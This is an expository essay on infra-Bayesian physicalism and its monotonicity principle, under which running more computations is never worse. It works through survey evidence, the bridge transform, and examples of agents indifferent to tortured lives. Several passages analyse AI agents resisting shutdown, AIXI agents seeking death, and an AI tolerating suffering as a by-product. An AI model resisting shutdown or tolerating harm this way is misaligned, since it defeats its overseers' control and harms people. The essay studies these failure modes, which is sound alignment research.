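These answers don't fit simply adding up happiness and subtracting suffering. If "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1, one extremely happy person outweighs nearly a hundred mildly unhappy ones, so just over 1% happy people would be enough in the top right cell. In the bottom left cell, more than 99% would have to be happy. Participants' answers shifted in the right direction as the intensities changed, but by much less than this method would require. They are a poor basis for an exact exchange rate between happiness and suffering, but they do show that most participants recognised a point below which a world is worse than nothing.

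However, when Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everybody is unhappy, the median answer was 100 people, not zero. They don't know why, but suggest that people may have cared about goods other than welfare. The question also presupposed a civilisation, so some participants may never have considered having none. In the same experiment, people slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Taken at face value, this preference violates monotonicity even for good lives, but several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions had ruled it out.

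In further experiments, participants preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers were less miserable than the rest, because that raised average welfare. This preference agrees with what a monotonicity principle would require. But when the experimenters prompted participants to reflect, they gave more weight to total welfare, which falls with each life of suffering. People therefore seem more likely to partly withdraw this judgement than to defend it.

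People's answers might also depend on which populations they can choose between. Stijn Bruers, one of two commissioned reviewers whose reviews are summarised in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, expects this and has only weak confidence in the finding that people treat added happiness and added suffering symmetrically. The second reviewer had doubts that might apply to any survey of this kind, while Reinstein, who wrote the summary, calls the work a strong start that needs following up. Bruers's doubt mainly concerns whether adding a happy person is good, so it gives little reason to think that people would stop objecting to adding a miserable one.

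### One's own future and other people's lives

Someone can judge a state worse than being dead and still judge a life that includes it better than nothing. The respondent who is indifferent between five healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones is an example. She prefers the longer life to dying at once, because it is worth five healthy years to her, but she would prefer the ten healthy years alone. Her preferences violate monotonicity because the ten bad years make her life worse in her view. The experiment with the empty world gives more direct evidence that people judge a whole life worse than nothing.

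Answers to the time trade-off can also reflect concern for other people. A respondent might give up healthy years to spare her family the work and distress of looking after her, in which case part of the negative value she reports comes from her preferences about others. The experiments on populations avoid this problem because participants have no place in the worlds they judge, but that also means they have no personal stake in their answers. Caviola and colleagues point out that people can rank one outcome above another without thinking it right to bring it about, so judging a world worse than nothing doesn't commit anyone to preventing it by any available means.

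The two kinds of preference can disagree about the same life. In one version of the experiment on happy and unhappy worlds, Caviola and colleagues told participants that good and bad experiences were equally intense, and that the people living these lives gave them equal weight. Anyone happy slightly more than half the time would therefore consider her own life better than nothing. Participants most often required 51% happiness, which matches her view, but on average they required about 60%. If someone is happy 55% of the time, her selfish preferences favour her existing, but the average participant would judge her life worse than nothing.

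## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism imply that running more computations is never worse?

An agent that follows infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) cannot agree with the many people who think a miserable life can make an empty world worse. Kosoy and Appel published the theory in 2021 as an account of how an agent should reason about a universe that it is part of. The monotonicity principle follows from two features of the theory: the agent can never be certain that a computation is not running somewhere, and it judges each option by its worst case. If the worst case always includes the computations the agent would like to prevent, preventing them makes no difference to its decision.

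### An agent inside the world it reasons about

Most mathematical models of agents separate the agent from its environment and connect the two only through actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent Cartesian. A real machine doesn't fit this model well, because somebody built it, it can break, and it is made of the same matter as everything around it.

The separation also makes the agent's hypotheses complicated. A Cartesian agent has to predict its own observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera, but the laws of physics describe particles and fields. Its hypothesis must therefore add bridge rules that specify where the agent is and how the state of the fields determines what the camera records. Agents that learn from experience usually give more weight to simpler hypotheses. This works less well if even the true hypothesis is complicated, and Kosoy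 and Appel suspect that the bridge rules take more information to specify than the laws of physics do.

Kosoy described one symptom when Filan interviewed her in *14*, the fourteenth episode of the podcast AXRP. Somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might now suppose that ordinary physics holds until all its pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because the laws of physics don't single out any camera. For a Cartesian agent, though, it is only slightly more complicated than the truth, since "all pixels black" is a very short description of an observation.

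Cartesian agents also have trouble evaluating theories of their own origin. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which counts in its favour. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count this as evidence for evolution.

In IBP, a hypothesis describes the universe without reference to anyone's observations. The agent knows its own program and works out whether that program runs in the universe described. If the program runs with a red room as its input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent no longer needs bridge rules, but it needs a way to tell which programs a physical world is running, and the bridge transform provides this.

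*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists several other problems that the theory handles, and presents this as evidence that the theory captures something important about agents. However, it also identifies a large gap, since as of April 2025 nobody had proved that a physicalist agent would learn to act well from experience.

### Values that outlast a theory of physics

An agent's values can also stop applying when its model of the world changes. Suppose engineers build a machine to make paperclips and define a paperclip as a bent piece of steel wire. If the machine comes to believe that the world consists of quantum fields, its best theory no longer includes wire, so its goal no longer refers to anything in the theory. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

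The engineers could attach a translation to each physical theory, so the machine could still find the paperclips among the fields. Kosoy and Appel object that the translation is another bridge rule and causes the same trouble. For example, once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, adding a rule that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red makes the hypothesis only slightly more complex.

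In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent values computations instead. A program has the same output whatever the world is made of, so a loss function defined on programs still applies if the physics changes. If a person's suffering is a computation, the agent's losses can depend on whether the universe runs it. A selfish agent cares about its own program with particular inputs, such as the sensations of a warm bath. The paperclip maker needs a theory of physics in which it can define paperclips. It then wants the universe to run the computations that, under that theory, make up a world with many paperclips.

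Not everybody will accept the consequences of this choice. The agent cannot value a paperclip more than an exact simulation of one, or care how many times the universe runs the same computation. Kosoy defended this indifference to Filan by arguing that the number of copies has no clear meaning. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. "More computations" in IBP therefore means more different computations, so a second tortured life counts as an addition only if it differs from the first in its details.

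### Which computations run

The theory starts with a set called Γ (gamma), each element of which assigns a conceivable output to every program that the agent considers. For example, one element gives 63 as the result of 7 × 9, while another gives 42. Most elements include at least one wrong output. The elements also assign outputs to programs that never finish, which causes no problem because nothing in the physical world could contradict those outputs.

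A history of the physical world is consistent with some elements of Γ and not with others. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator and the display reads 63, that history is inconsistent with every element that gives 42 for 7 × 9. The elements consistent with the history form a subset of Γ called α (alpha). According to α, a program runs if every element of α assigns it the same output. If α contained some elements that gave 16 for 7 × 9 and others that gave 42, nothing in the physical world could depend on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that in such a world nobody could even have arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

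Take two programs, P and Q, that each output 0 or 1, and suppose that both in fact output 0. Γ then has four elements, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the output of P and the second is the output of Q. Some of the possible subsets are:

| α | What its elements agree on | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing | Neither program |
| {00, 01} | P outputs 0 | P |
| {00, 10} | Q outputs 0 | Q |
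| {00} | Both outputs | P and Q |
| {00, 11} | P and Q have the same output | Neither program fully |

The last row shows why Kosoy and Appel use subsets of Γ rather than a list of running programs. In that row, the physical world depends on whether the two outputs match, but not on what they are.

**A larger α means that fewer computations run**, because α contains the answers that the physical world leaves open. No program runs when α is all of Γ, the largest it can be, and every program runs when α has only one element.

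The agent's loss function assigns a loss to each pair (*y*, α), where *y* is the correct element of Γ. *y* must belong to α, since the physical world cannot be inconsistent with the truth. The loss can depend on both *y* and α, but the monotonicity principle concerns α, so the examples below mostly ignore *y*.

### The bridge transform

The agent doesn't observe α directly. It must infer which programs run from its beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy explained this by comparing the case where a program outputs 0 with the case where it outputs 1. If the physical world would look completely different in the two cases, the universe is running the program. If it would look the same, the agent has no sign that the program is running.

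Let Φ (phi) be the set of physical histories that a hypothesis covers. The hypothesis Θ (theta) is a set of contributions on pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is an element of Γ and *x* is a history in Φ. A contribution assigns weights to these pairs as a probability distribution would, except that the weights may add up to less than one. Θ contains many contributions because the agent has Knightian uncertainty, and for each one, it also contains every contribution with lower weights.

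The bridge transform turns Θ into a new set, Br(Θ), whose contributions are on triples (*y*, α, *x*) and so include a belief about what runs. A contribution *ω* (omega) belongs to Br(Θ) if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Consistency:** *ω* gives weight to a triple only if *y* ∈ α.
- **Substitution:** pr χ *s*∗ *ω* ∈ Θ for every function *s* from Γ to Γ.

The symbols in the substitution condition apply from right to left. First, *s*∗ replaces *y* with *s*(*y*) in every triple. Then χ discards any triple in which the replacement lies outside α. Finally, pr drops α from the remaining triples, leaving pairs. Θ must already contain the resulting contribution. This means that if the physical world leaves an answer open, the hypothesis must allow the same physical history with that answer.

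For example, suppose there is only one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a computer shows its output on a screen. Then Γ is {0, 1}. P runs if α is {0} or {1}, and does not run if α is {0, 1}. The agent has no view about which output is more likely, so Θ allows the pairs (0, "screen shows 0") and (1, "screen shows 1") with any probabilities.

The agent concludes that P is certainly running, because triples in which P does not run fail the substitution condition. One such triple is (0, {0, 1}, "screen shows 0"). Replacing the output 0 with 1 gives (1, {0, 1}, "screen shows 0"). The new output lies in α, so χ keeps the triple, and dropping α leaves (1, "screen shows 0"), which Θ does not allow. The triple (0, {0}, "screen shows 0"), in which P does run, meets the condition. Replacing the output 0 with 1 there gives an output outside α, so χ discards the triple and nothing remains that could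 conflict with Θ.

Now suppose that the screen is blank whatever P's output is. Θ allows (0, "blank") and (1, "blank"). The triple (0, {0, 1}, "blank") passes this time, because replacing 0 with 1 gives a pair that Θ allows. But (0, {0}, "blank") also passes, for the same reason as before. The results are:

| Physical world | Can P be not running? | Can P be running? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows P's output | No | Yes |
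| Screen is blank either way | Yes | Yes |

The second column contains a "no" and the third does not. Physical evidence can show that a program runs, but a lack of evidence never shows that it doesn't.

Evidence can also be partial. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if P outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for a lit lamp and by 0.1 for an unlit one, for a total of 0.4. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that this overlap is the highest possible probability that P is not running. The agent therefore knows that the probability that P is running is at least 0.6 and could be as high as 1.

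The bridge transform gives useful answers only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. Suppose the screen is blank and the agent assigns each output of P a probability of exactly one half. To represent P as not running, a contribution would give weight one half to each of (0, {0, 1}, "blank") and (1, {0, 1}, "blank"). Replacing the output 0 with 1 in the first triple puts the whole weight on output 1, but the hypothesis allows only half. The contribution fails, so the agent concludes that P is running even though it has seen nothing that depends on P.

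Kosoy says that with single probability distributions, more or less every program counts as running all the time. Similarly, if an agent is certain of a program's output, that program counts as running. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something has computed 7 × 9.

### Why the agent can't rule a computation out

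The blank screen is an instance of a general result. For any contribution that a hypothesis allows, we can attach to each pair (*y*, *x*) the smallest possible α, which contains only *y*. This satisfies the substitution condition, because α contains nothing else to replace *y* with. When α has only one element, every program runs. The agent must therefore allow for the possibility that every program is running, whatever it believes about physics.

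Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.4 extends this to the cases in between. It uses an order on triples in which (*y*, α, *x*) is at or below (*y*, α′, *x*) whenever α ⊆ α′, so more computations run lower in the order. The proposition states that Br(Θ) is downward closed, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it also contains any contribution that results from moving weight down. So if a hypothesis allows P to run without Q, it also allows P and Q to run together.

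*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* gives a short proof. Making α smaller makes it harder for a replacement to lie in α, so the substitution step discards at least as much weight as before, and the remaining weights are no higher. Since Θ contains every contribution with lower weights than one of its members, any contribution that satisfied the condition before the change still satisfies it.

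Kosoy and Appel want this result because any description of the world might leave out detail, and a closer look might reveal more computations. They therefore require that learning more only narrow down which computations the agent thinks might be running.

A sealed box illustrates this requirement. A coarse description includes only the box, which looks the same whether P outputs 0 or 1. A finer description also includes a chip inside the box that stores P's output. The chip works like the screen that shows the output, so P is certainly running under the finer description. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that P was not running, opening the box would have added a possibility that the agent had already excluded. To avoid this, the coarse description must allow P to be running from the start.

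Two propositions state the requirement exactly. Proposition 2.9 covers an agent that becomes less uncertain without changing its vocabulary:

if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

Proposition 2.10 covers an agent that moves to a finer description. Let *t* be the function that takes each detailed state to its coarse version, such as from "box with a chip storing 0" to "box". For any hypothesis Θ about the detailed states,

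*t*(Br(Θ)) ⊆ Br(*t*(Θ)).

The left side is what the agent believes if it works out which programs run from the detailed states, and then forgets the detail. The right side is what it believes if it never had the detail. Everything on the left must already be on the right. (The amended bridge transform of 2025 lets an agent conclude that a program is not running, but loses the property in Proposition 2.9.)

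Kosoy applied the same reasoning to fundamental physics when she spoke to Filan. Even if a description in terms of quantum fields seems complete, something smaller underneath the fields might encode large numbers of suffering people. The agent therefore can't be sure, at any level of description, that no other computations are running.

A coarse description can't reasonably be expected to prove that a computation is absent, but IBP requires more. A person looking at a sealed box will grant that it might contain a chip running P, but think this very unlikely. Under Proposition 2.10, the agent cannot assign the chip a low probability like this. One of the finer hypotheses is that the chip is certainly there, so the coarse hypothesis must allow P to be running with probability 1. It must also allow for every other finer hypothesis that fits it, however contrived.

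### From downward closure to monotonicity

To evaluate a policy, the agent first discards the possibilities in which its program doesn't follow that policy. It then applies the worst-case rule to the contributions that remain. In the simplest version, the agent checks only *y* to see what its program does, so the remaining set is still downward closed.

Suppose an agent's loss function assigns a higher loss when a certain program runs. Whatever the agent does, its beliefs allow for the possibility that the program is running. The agent judges each action by its worst case and, as Kosoy told Filan, "the worst case is always that it runs". The agent therefore expects the same loss whether or not it tries to prevent the program from running.

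Proposition 3.1 turns this into a formula. For any loss function *f*, define

*f*_max(*w*) = max { *f*(*v*) : *v* ≤ *w* },

where *v* ≤ *w* means that *v* is at or below *w* in the order. In IBP, *f*_max gives each world the highest loss among all the worlds that run at least the same computations. The proposition states that *f* and *f*_max have the same worst-case expected loss over any downward closed set of contributions.

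The proof starts with the contribution that is worst for *f*_max and moves the weight on each world *w* to whichever world at or below *w* has the highest loss under *f*. The new contribution is still in the set, because the set is downward closed. Its expected loss under *f* equals the old contribution's expected loss under *f*_max, so the worst case for *f* is at least as bad as the worst case for *f*_max. It can't be worse, because *f* is never higher than *f*_max.

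The function *f*_max never falls as α grows, whatever *f* is. It is the monotone hull of *f*, the lowest monotone function that is nowhere below *f*. The agent makes the same decisions with any loss function as it would with that function's hull. Kosoy and Appel therefore suggest requiring the loss function to be monotone, and this requirement is the monotonicity principle in IBP.

The formula looks almost the same as the one for goods with free disposal, where a shopper's values are monotone because she can get rid of what she doesn't want. An IBP agent's values are monotone instead because it can never be sure that what it doesn't want is absent.

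### Two coloured rooms

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience moving from one to the other. The two relevant computations are the agent deciding what to do in the red room and the agent deciding what to do in the green room. If *L* is its loss function, the principle requires that

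*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red only) ≥ *L*(both) and *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green only) ≥ *L*(both).

To connect this with α, suppose the agent raises either its left or its right hand in each room. Γ then has four elements, one for each combination of hands. If neither computation runs, α contains all four. If only one runs, it settles which hand the agent raises in that room, so α contains two. If both run, α contains one. The losses therefore fall or stay the same as α shrinks.

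As with the four worlds made up of a good life and a life of torture, only the order of the two middle cases, seeing only the red room and seeing only the green room, is left open. With losses of 10 for neither, 9 for red only, 1 for green only and 0 for both, the agent likes the green room far more than the red one. But it cannot prefer seeing nothing to seeing only the red room, or prefer seeing only the green room to seeing both.

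### A happy life and a tortured one

Let H be the computation of a happy life and S the computation of a life of torture. Suppose the designers give an agent these losses: 5 if neither runs, 0 if only H runs, 10 if only S runs, and 5 if both run. Under these losses, the happy life is as good as the tortured life is bad, and a world with only S is worse than a world with neither.

To find the monotone hull, take each world in turn and look for the highest stated loss among the worlds that run at least the same computations:

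| What runs | Stated loss | Worlds that run at least this much | Monotone hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | Neither, H, S, both | 10 |
| H only | 0 | H, both | 5 |
| S only | 10 | S, both | 10 |
| H and S | 5 | Both | 5 |

The agent decides by the last column. It is indifferent between a world with neither computation and a world with only S, since both have a loss of 10. It is also indifferent between H alone and H together with S, since both have a loss of 5. It still prefers a world with H to a world without it.

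In the stated losses, S raises the loss by 5 whether or not H runs, but in the hull S makes no difference. The same happens with any number of computations if the designers start from a fixed loss, add an amount for each bad computation that runs and subtract an amount for each good one. The worst case for any world is then that every bad computation runs and no good ones run beyond those already known to. The agent's loss becomes the fixed loss, plus the total for all the bad computations, minus the total for the good ones known to run, so only the good computations can change its decisions.

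The agent doesn't want the torture to happen, but it decides as if S were already running somewhere it can't observe. Since the number of copies doesn't matter to it, running S deliberately doesn't increase the loss.

More evidence would not change this. The agent can have several hypotheses, and it assigns ordinary probabilities to them. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to a hypothesis under which the universe would almost certainly look empty to any observer. The bridge transform applies to each hypothesis separately, so this hypothesis still includes the possibility that S is running, with no probability attached to it.

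An agent maximizing ordinary expected utility would treat the two worlds very differently. If she thought there was a one in a million chance that S was running unseen in an apparently empty world, and was otherwise sure that nothing was running, her expected loss for that world would be 5.000005. Her loss for a world she knew contained only S would be 10. She would give up a lot to avoid the second world, while the IBP agent would give up nothing.

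Her preference depends on assigning a probability to the hidden torture. An IBP agent can't get such a probability simply by replacing its set of contributions with a single distribution over physics and the outputs of programs. Under the bridge transform, nearly every program would then count as running, so the agent could no longer tell a world that runs S from one that doesn't.

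## What would an agent that obeyed this principle do?

An agent that obeyed the monotonicity principle would give up nothing to stop somebody creating a life of torture. It would still protect people whose lives are good, and it would try to make a suffering person happy. But it could never think a world would be better off empty. Kosoy and Appel accept that their theory, IBP, has these consequences, and they find them odd. In a review about a year after the theory came out, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim. She still considered IBP her best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it.

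### Ending a bad life and improving one

Take again the agent whose designers stated losses of 5 for an empty world, 0 for a happy life, 10 for a tortured life and 5 for both. It decides by the monotone hull, which gives 10, 5, 10 and 5. The two sets of losses disagree about how much each of these actions matters:

| Action | Change in stated loss | Change in the agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a tortured life with a happy one | −10 | −5 |
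| Replace a happy life with a tortured one | +10 | +5 |
| End a tortured life, leaving nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Add a tortured life beside a happy one | +5 | 0 |

The agent would make sacrifices to turn the tortured life into a happy one, or to prevent the reverse. But it values the rescue only for the happiness that follows. If the torture can end only with the person's death, the agent sees no value in ending it, so it could never agree with a doctor who thinks a patient in unrelievable pain would be better off dead.

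The same holds for whole worlds, so the agent would consider no outcome worse than the total destruction of the universe. If somebody created a second universe, with no connection to this one, that contained a billion different tortured lives and nothing else, the agent would not consider it bad. (Kosoy notes that these claims set aside the loss function's dependence on what programs output, but she doesn't think including it would change them much.) A commenter on the theory compares hellish environments to a minefield left over from a war, which a shower of meteorites would probably improve. An IBP agent would see no benefit in destroying a world built for torture unless something good could replace it.

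Under the principle, running more computations is never worse, but it isn't necessarily better. The agent in the table would therefore create tortured lives only as a means to something else, or by chance when its options were tied. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, which objects to using the theory in an AI assistant, goes too far in saying that such an AI will always choose to run more computations.

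### Death and copies of a selfish agent

For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel start with a loss *L*(*d*) for each complete life *d*, which is a sequence of actions and observations up to some fixed time. The agent may die before then, and the universe may run several copies of it that see different things. They combine these possibilities as follows:

*L*_phys = min over *h* of [ max of *L*(*d*) over the complete lives *d* that begin with *h* ].

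Here *h* ranges over the histories that copies of the agent experience. If a copy dies early, the formula treats the rest of its life as having gone as badly as possible. The agent's overall loss is the loss of its best-off copy.

Suppose that a complete life lasts two days, and the losses are 0 for two good days, 4 for a good day and then a bad one, 6 for a bad day and then a good one, and 10 for two bad days. Then:

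| What the copies experience | Loss |
|---|---|
| One copy has two good days | 0 |
| One copy has a good day, then a bad day | 4 |
| One copy has a good day, then dies | 4 |
| One copy has a bad day, then dies | 10 |
| One copy has two good days, another has two bad days | 0 |

After a good first day, death is exactly as bad as a bad second day. If the second day has a 10% chance of being good, living through it has an expected loss of 3.6, so the agent would rather live. Kosoy and Appel remark that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. But designers could still discourage resistance by assigning a high loss to every life in which the agent resists being switched off, because the principle only compares death with living on after the same actions.

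An extra copy never increases the loss. In the last row, for example, the second copy's two bad days add nothing because the first copy is better off. The agent would let any number of copies suffer if that slightly improved the best-off one. It might not even need to change its surroundings. Kosoy and Appel say that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them. So if it could simulate itself living through two good days, it would have nothing left to gain.

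Kosoy and Appel concede that this formula is somewhat arbitrary. A different one might add up the copies' experiences instead of taking the best. But under any formula that obeys the principle, a selfish agent must rank death at the bottom and can never regret an additional copy. For an agent that cares about other people, the equivalent of death is the destruction of everything it cares about, so it could accept being switched off if other people were no worse off.

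### When death is best or worst for AIXI

Death need not be the worst outcome in other theories of ideal agents. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a Cartesian agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing observations, so its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than one. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016 that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it receives a reward of zero forever.

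The sign of the rewards then determines whether death is good or bad. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, and if they lie between −1 and 0, nothing is better. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.2 per step. Living is worth 2 and death is worth 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −8 and it prefers to die.

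Adding a constant to every utility leaves preferences unchanged, but the designers haven't changed the utility of death, because a dead agent receives no rewards for them to reduce. To preserve the agent's preferences, they would also have to lower the value of death from 0 to −10.

An AIXI-style agent with both positive and negative rewards can rank some lives as worse than death, which no choice of losses allows in IBP. But if its designers put the zero in the wrong place, the agent could seek its own death.

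Cole Wyeth and Hutter argued in 2025 that the missing probability could just as naturally represent ignorance about what happens next. A cautious agent might then assign it the value of the worst possible continuation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is zero reward from then on, which has the same value as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation over ten steps is worth −10, so the agent in the example would choose to live, which is worth −8. An AIXI-style agent that reasons this way treats an unfinished life much as Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent does, and it no longer sees the end of its observations as an escape.

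### Torture for an ice cream

The critical essay that describes IBP agents as acting as if no event had negative value also argues that the worst-case rule causes similar trouble without physicalism. In its example, an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing him for a hundred years. According to the essay, the agent does so.

The argument needs two premises. One is that the agent assumes the worst about every part of the universe it hasn't observed. For all it knows, the inside of every quark is full of suffering people, including vast numbers of exact copies of the man it is about to torture. The other is that the badness of torturing *n* identical copies grows less than proportionally with *n*.

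Suppose that the badness is 1,000,000 × √*n*, that the agent assumes 10¹² hidden copies exist, and that the ice cream is worth 1. One more copy adds

1,000,000 × (√(10¹² + 1) − √10¹²) ≈ 1,000,000 × 1/(2 × 1,000,000) = 0.5.

This is less than the value of the ice cream. Hidden ice creams would be good news, and the agent assumes the worst, so it treats this ice cream as the only one of its kind and doesn't discount it in the same way.

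Other ways of counting copies give very different answers, even though each of these rules assigns the same badness to the first copy:

| Badness of *n* copies | Added by one more copy after 10¹² |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 × *n* | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 × √*n* | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 × (1 + ln *n*) | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000, however many there are | 0 |

The agent refuses under the first rule and accepts under the others. The argument works only if the badness of an additional copy shrinks towards zero. It isn't enough for later copies to count for less than the first, because if each counted half as much, one more would still add 500,000.

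The discount alone doesn't cause the problem either. An ordinary expected utility maximizer might also believe the universe is enormous, but have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams. If it assumed 10¹² copies of each and used the square-root rule for both, the torture would add 0.5 to the bad side and the ice cream 0.0000005 to the good side. The torture would still matter a million times as much as the ice cream, so the agent would refuse.

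### Why discount copies at all?

Someone could avoid the ice-cream result by claiming that a second identical victim is as bad as the first. The essay argues against this because running a simulation of a person in torment on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad as running it on one. This example is much like Kosoy's computer that calculates every byte twice.

Kosoy also gave Filan the example of a computer with thicker wires. A thick wire carries the same signal as a thin one, and we could think of it as two thin wires side by side. If two thin-wired computers running the same program contain two victims, it is hard to explain why one thick-wired computer running it contains only one. Yet thickening the wires doesn't seem to harm anybody.

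This makes it doubtful that there is always a definite number of copies, but it doesn't show that the number never matters. There may be no exact number of clouds in the sky, but some skies are still cloudier than others. The argument also gives little support to the square-root rule, which needs a definite *n* as much as the proportional rule does. Only complete indifference to copies, which is Kosoy's view, removes the need to count. People who think of two clones in separate cells as two victims probably won't consider the wires a good enough reason to change their minds.

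Counting every copy in full would mean reworking IBP, as the essay points out. Proportional badness also makes the worst case harder to define. If the agent must allow for any number of hidden victims, the worst case is infinitely bad whatever it does, so the rule can't rank its options.

Kosoy's reply to the essay questions its other premise. Under the worst-case rule, an agent concludes that anything might be hidden inside the quarks only if its Knightian uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP assumes this to guarantee that a more detailed description never adds possibilities. Kosoy conjectures that the guarantee matters for learning, but says nobody knows whether it is necessary.

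Her reply makes a large difference outside IBP. Suppose an agent gives probability *p* to a hypothesis that rules out hidden copies, and the rest to one that allows 10¹² of them. It applies the worst-case rule within each hypothesis and averages the results. Under the square-root rule, torturing the man then adds

*p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5.

This exceeds the value of the ice cream whenever *p* is above about one in two million. An agent that thought it even slightly plausible that quarks contain no people would refuse the offer. So the problem can arise without physicalism, as the essay says, but only for an agent that is almost certain its hypotheses can't exclude hidden suffering. In IBP, no hypothesis can exclude it, because the bridge transform is downward closed.

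### Would an AI with this flaw still serve its user?

Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with monotone values would still act nearly optimally for a user whose values are not monotone. Their argument depends on opportunity cost. A computer that runs a tortured life could run a happy one instead, and the AI prefers the happy one. If there are only enough resources for 100 lives, the user wants 100 happy lives and no tortured ones. The AI doesn't mind torture, but its best outcome is also 100 happy lives.

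The two can come apart if suffering is a by-product of something good. Suppose the AI has two ways to use the resources. The careful method spends some of them on preventing suffering and produces 90 happy lives. The careless method produces 91 happy lives and 9 tortured ones. If each happy life is worth 1, the totals are:

| | Careful method | Careless method |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the AI | 90 | 91 |
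| Total for a user who counts a tortured life as −1 | 90 | 82 |
| Total for a user who counts a tortured life as −100 | 90 | −809 |

The AI chooses the careless method. This is a modest loss for the first user because, by the opportunity-cost argument, each tortured life takes up space that the AI would rather fill with a happy one. For the second user, the result is much worse than nothing. The argument limits how many tortured lives the AI would tolerate, but not how bad each one is. It also depends on a tortured life taking up about as much space as a happy one. If suffering needed only a simple mind and happiness a complex one, a small share of the resources could support many victims.

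The AI may also have more resources than it can put to good use. It gains nothing from running the same happy life twice, so it would have to run different lives, perhaps less and less happy ones. Once it ran out of lives it valued, it would be indifferent between leaving the remaining resources unused and using them for torture.

Kosoy and Appel make an exception for an AI that serves several users by creating a separate world for each. One user's ideal world might seem like hell to another, who would prefer that it didn't exist. The AI can't count that world's existence as a cost to the second user. Opportunity cost doesn't give the AI a reason to avoid creating it either, because the AI has set aside the resources for the first user and would not otherwise spend them on the second.

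The critical essay strongly opposes relying on the claim that such an AI wouldn't create much suffering. Kosoy answers that she isn't proposing to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her. She sees the work as a research direction that might eventually justify enough confidence to build one, and says nobody is close to that now.

She has, however, proposed a way to use the theory in an AI assistant, called PreDCA. The assistant would identify its user, infer a utility function from what the user did before the assistant existed, and act on it. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* warns that the inference could go wrong even if Kosoy is right about copies, because users would keep many of their ordinary intuitions about computations. Suppose a user once paid to switch off a simulation of somebody being tortured. The assistant can't infer that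 the user wanted the torture to stop. It would have to find another explanation, such as that the user wanted the computer for something else, and might then devote itself to providing that other thing.

The critique also objects that IBP identifies the computations whose outputs the physical world carries information about, rather than the ones that actually run. For example, one program might look for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent, while another looks for a contradiction in them. If the first succeeds, the second can't, so running only the first also reveals something about the second. Similarly, if an assistant that tries to bring about happy lives found a shortcut to the output of a happy life, it could count that life as running although nobody had lived it.

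## Can the formalism be changed so that some computations count as bad?

The formalism can be changed in this way. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of IBP, with mathematics by Kosoy, in which an agent can conclude that a computation is not running. The agent can therefore prefer an empty world to one that contains only a life of torture. This version loses a property that Kosoy and Appel wanted their theory to have, and its agents still can't confirm by observation that nothing bad is running out of sight. Another response is to keep the bridge transform and change the worst-case rule, but the alternatives to that rule cause other problems.

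### The fix that Kosoy and Appel distrusted

The original bridge transform always allows for extra computations that nobody can observe. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel mention a "cheap" way to stop this by keeping only the maximal points of the transform and the averages of those points. In their order, possibilities with fewer running computations rank higher, so the maximal points are those with as few running computations as the physical evidence permits.

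In the earlier example of a screen that stays blank whatever program P outputs, the fix keeps only the possibilities in which P is not running. If the screen instead shows P's output, P is running in every possibility, so the fix changes nothing.

Kosoy and Appel didn't adopt this change. They objected that a more precise belief about physics would no longer always give a more precise belief about computations. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn "in some way", but didn't say how or prove that it would.

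### A weaker condition on hypotheses

Kosoy later found that a coherent belief about which computations are running requires less than the original bridge transform imposes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren's account of this result, calls beliefs that meet these weaker requirements "computationalist hypotheses".

A computationalist hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on pairs (*y*, α). As before, *y* gives the correct output of every program, and α contains all the answers that the physical world leaves open. Θ must contain every average of its members and every contribution with lower weights. It must also satisfy two conditions, which closely resemble those in the bridge transform:

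- **Consistency:** a contribution in Θ gives weight to a pair only if *y* ∈ α.
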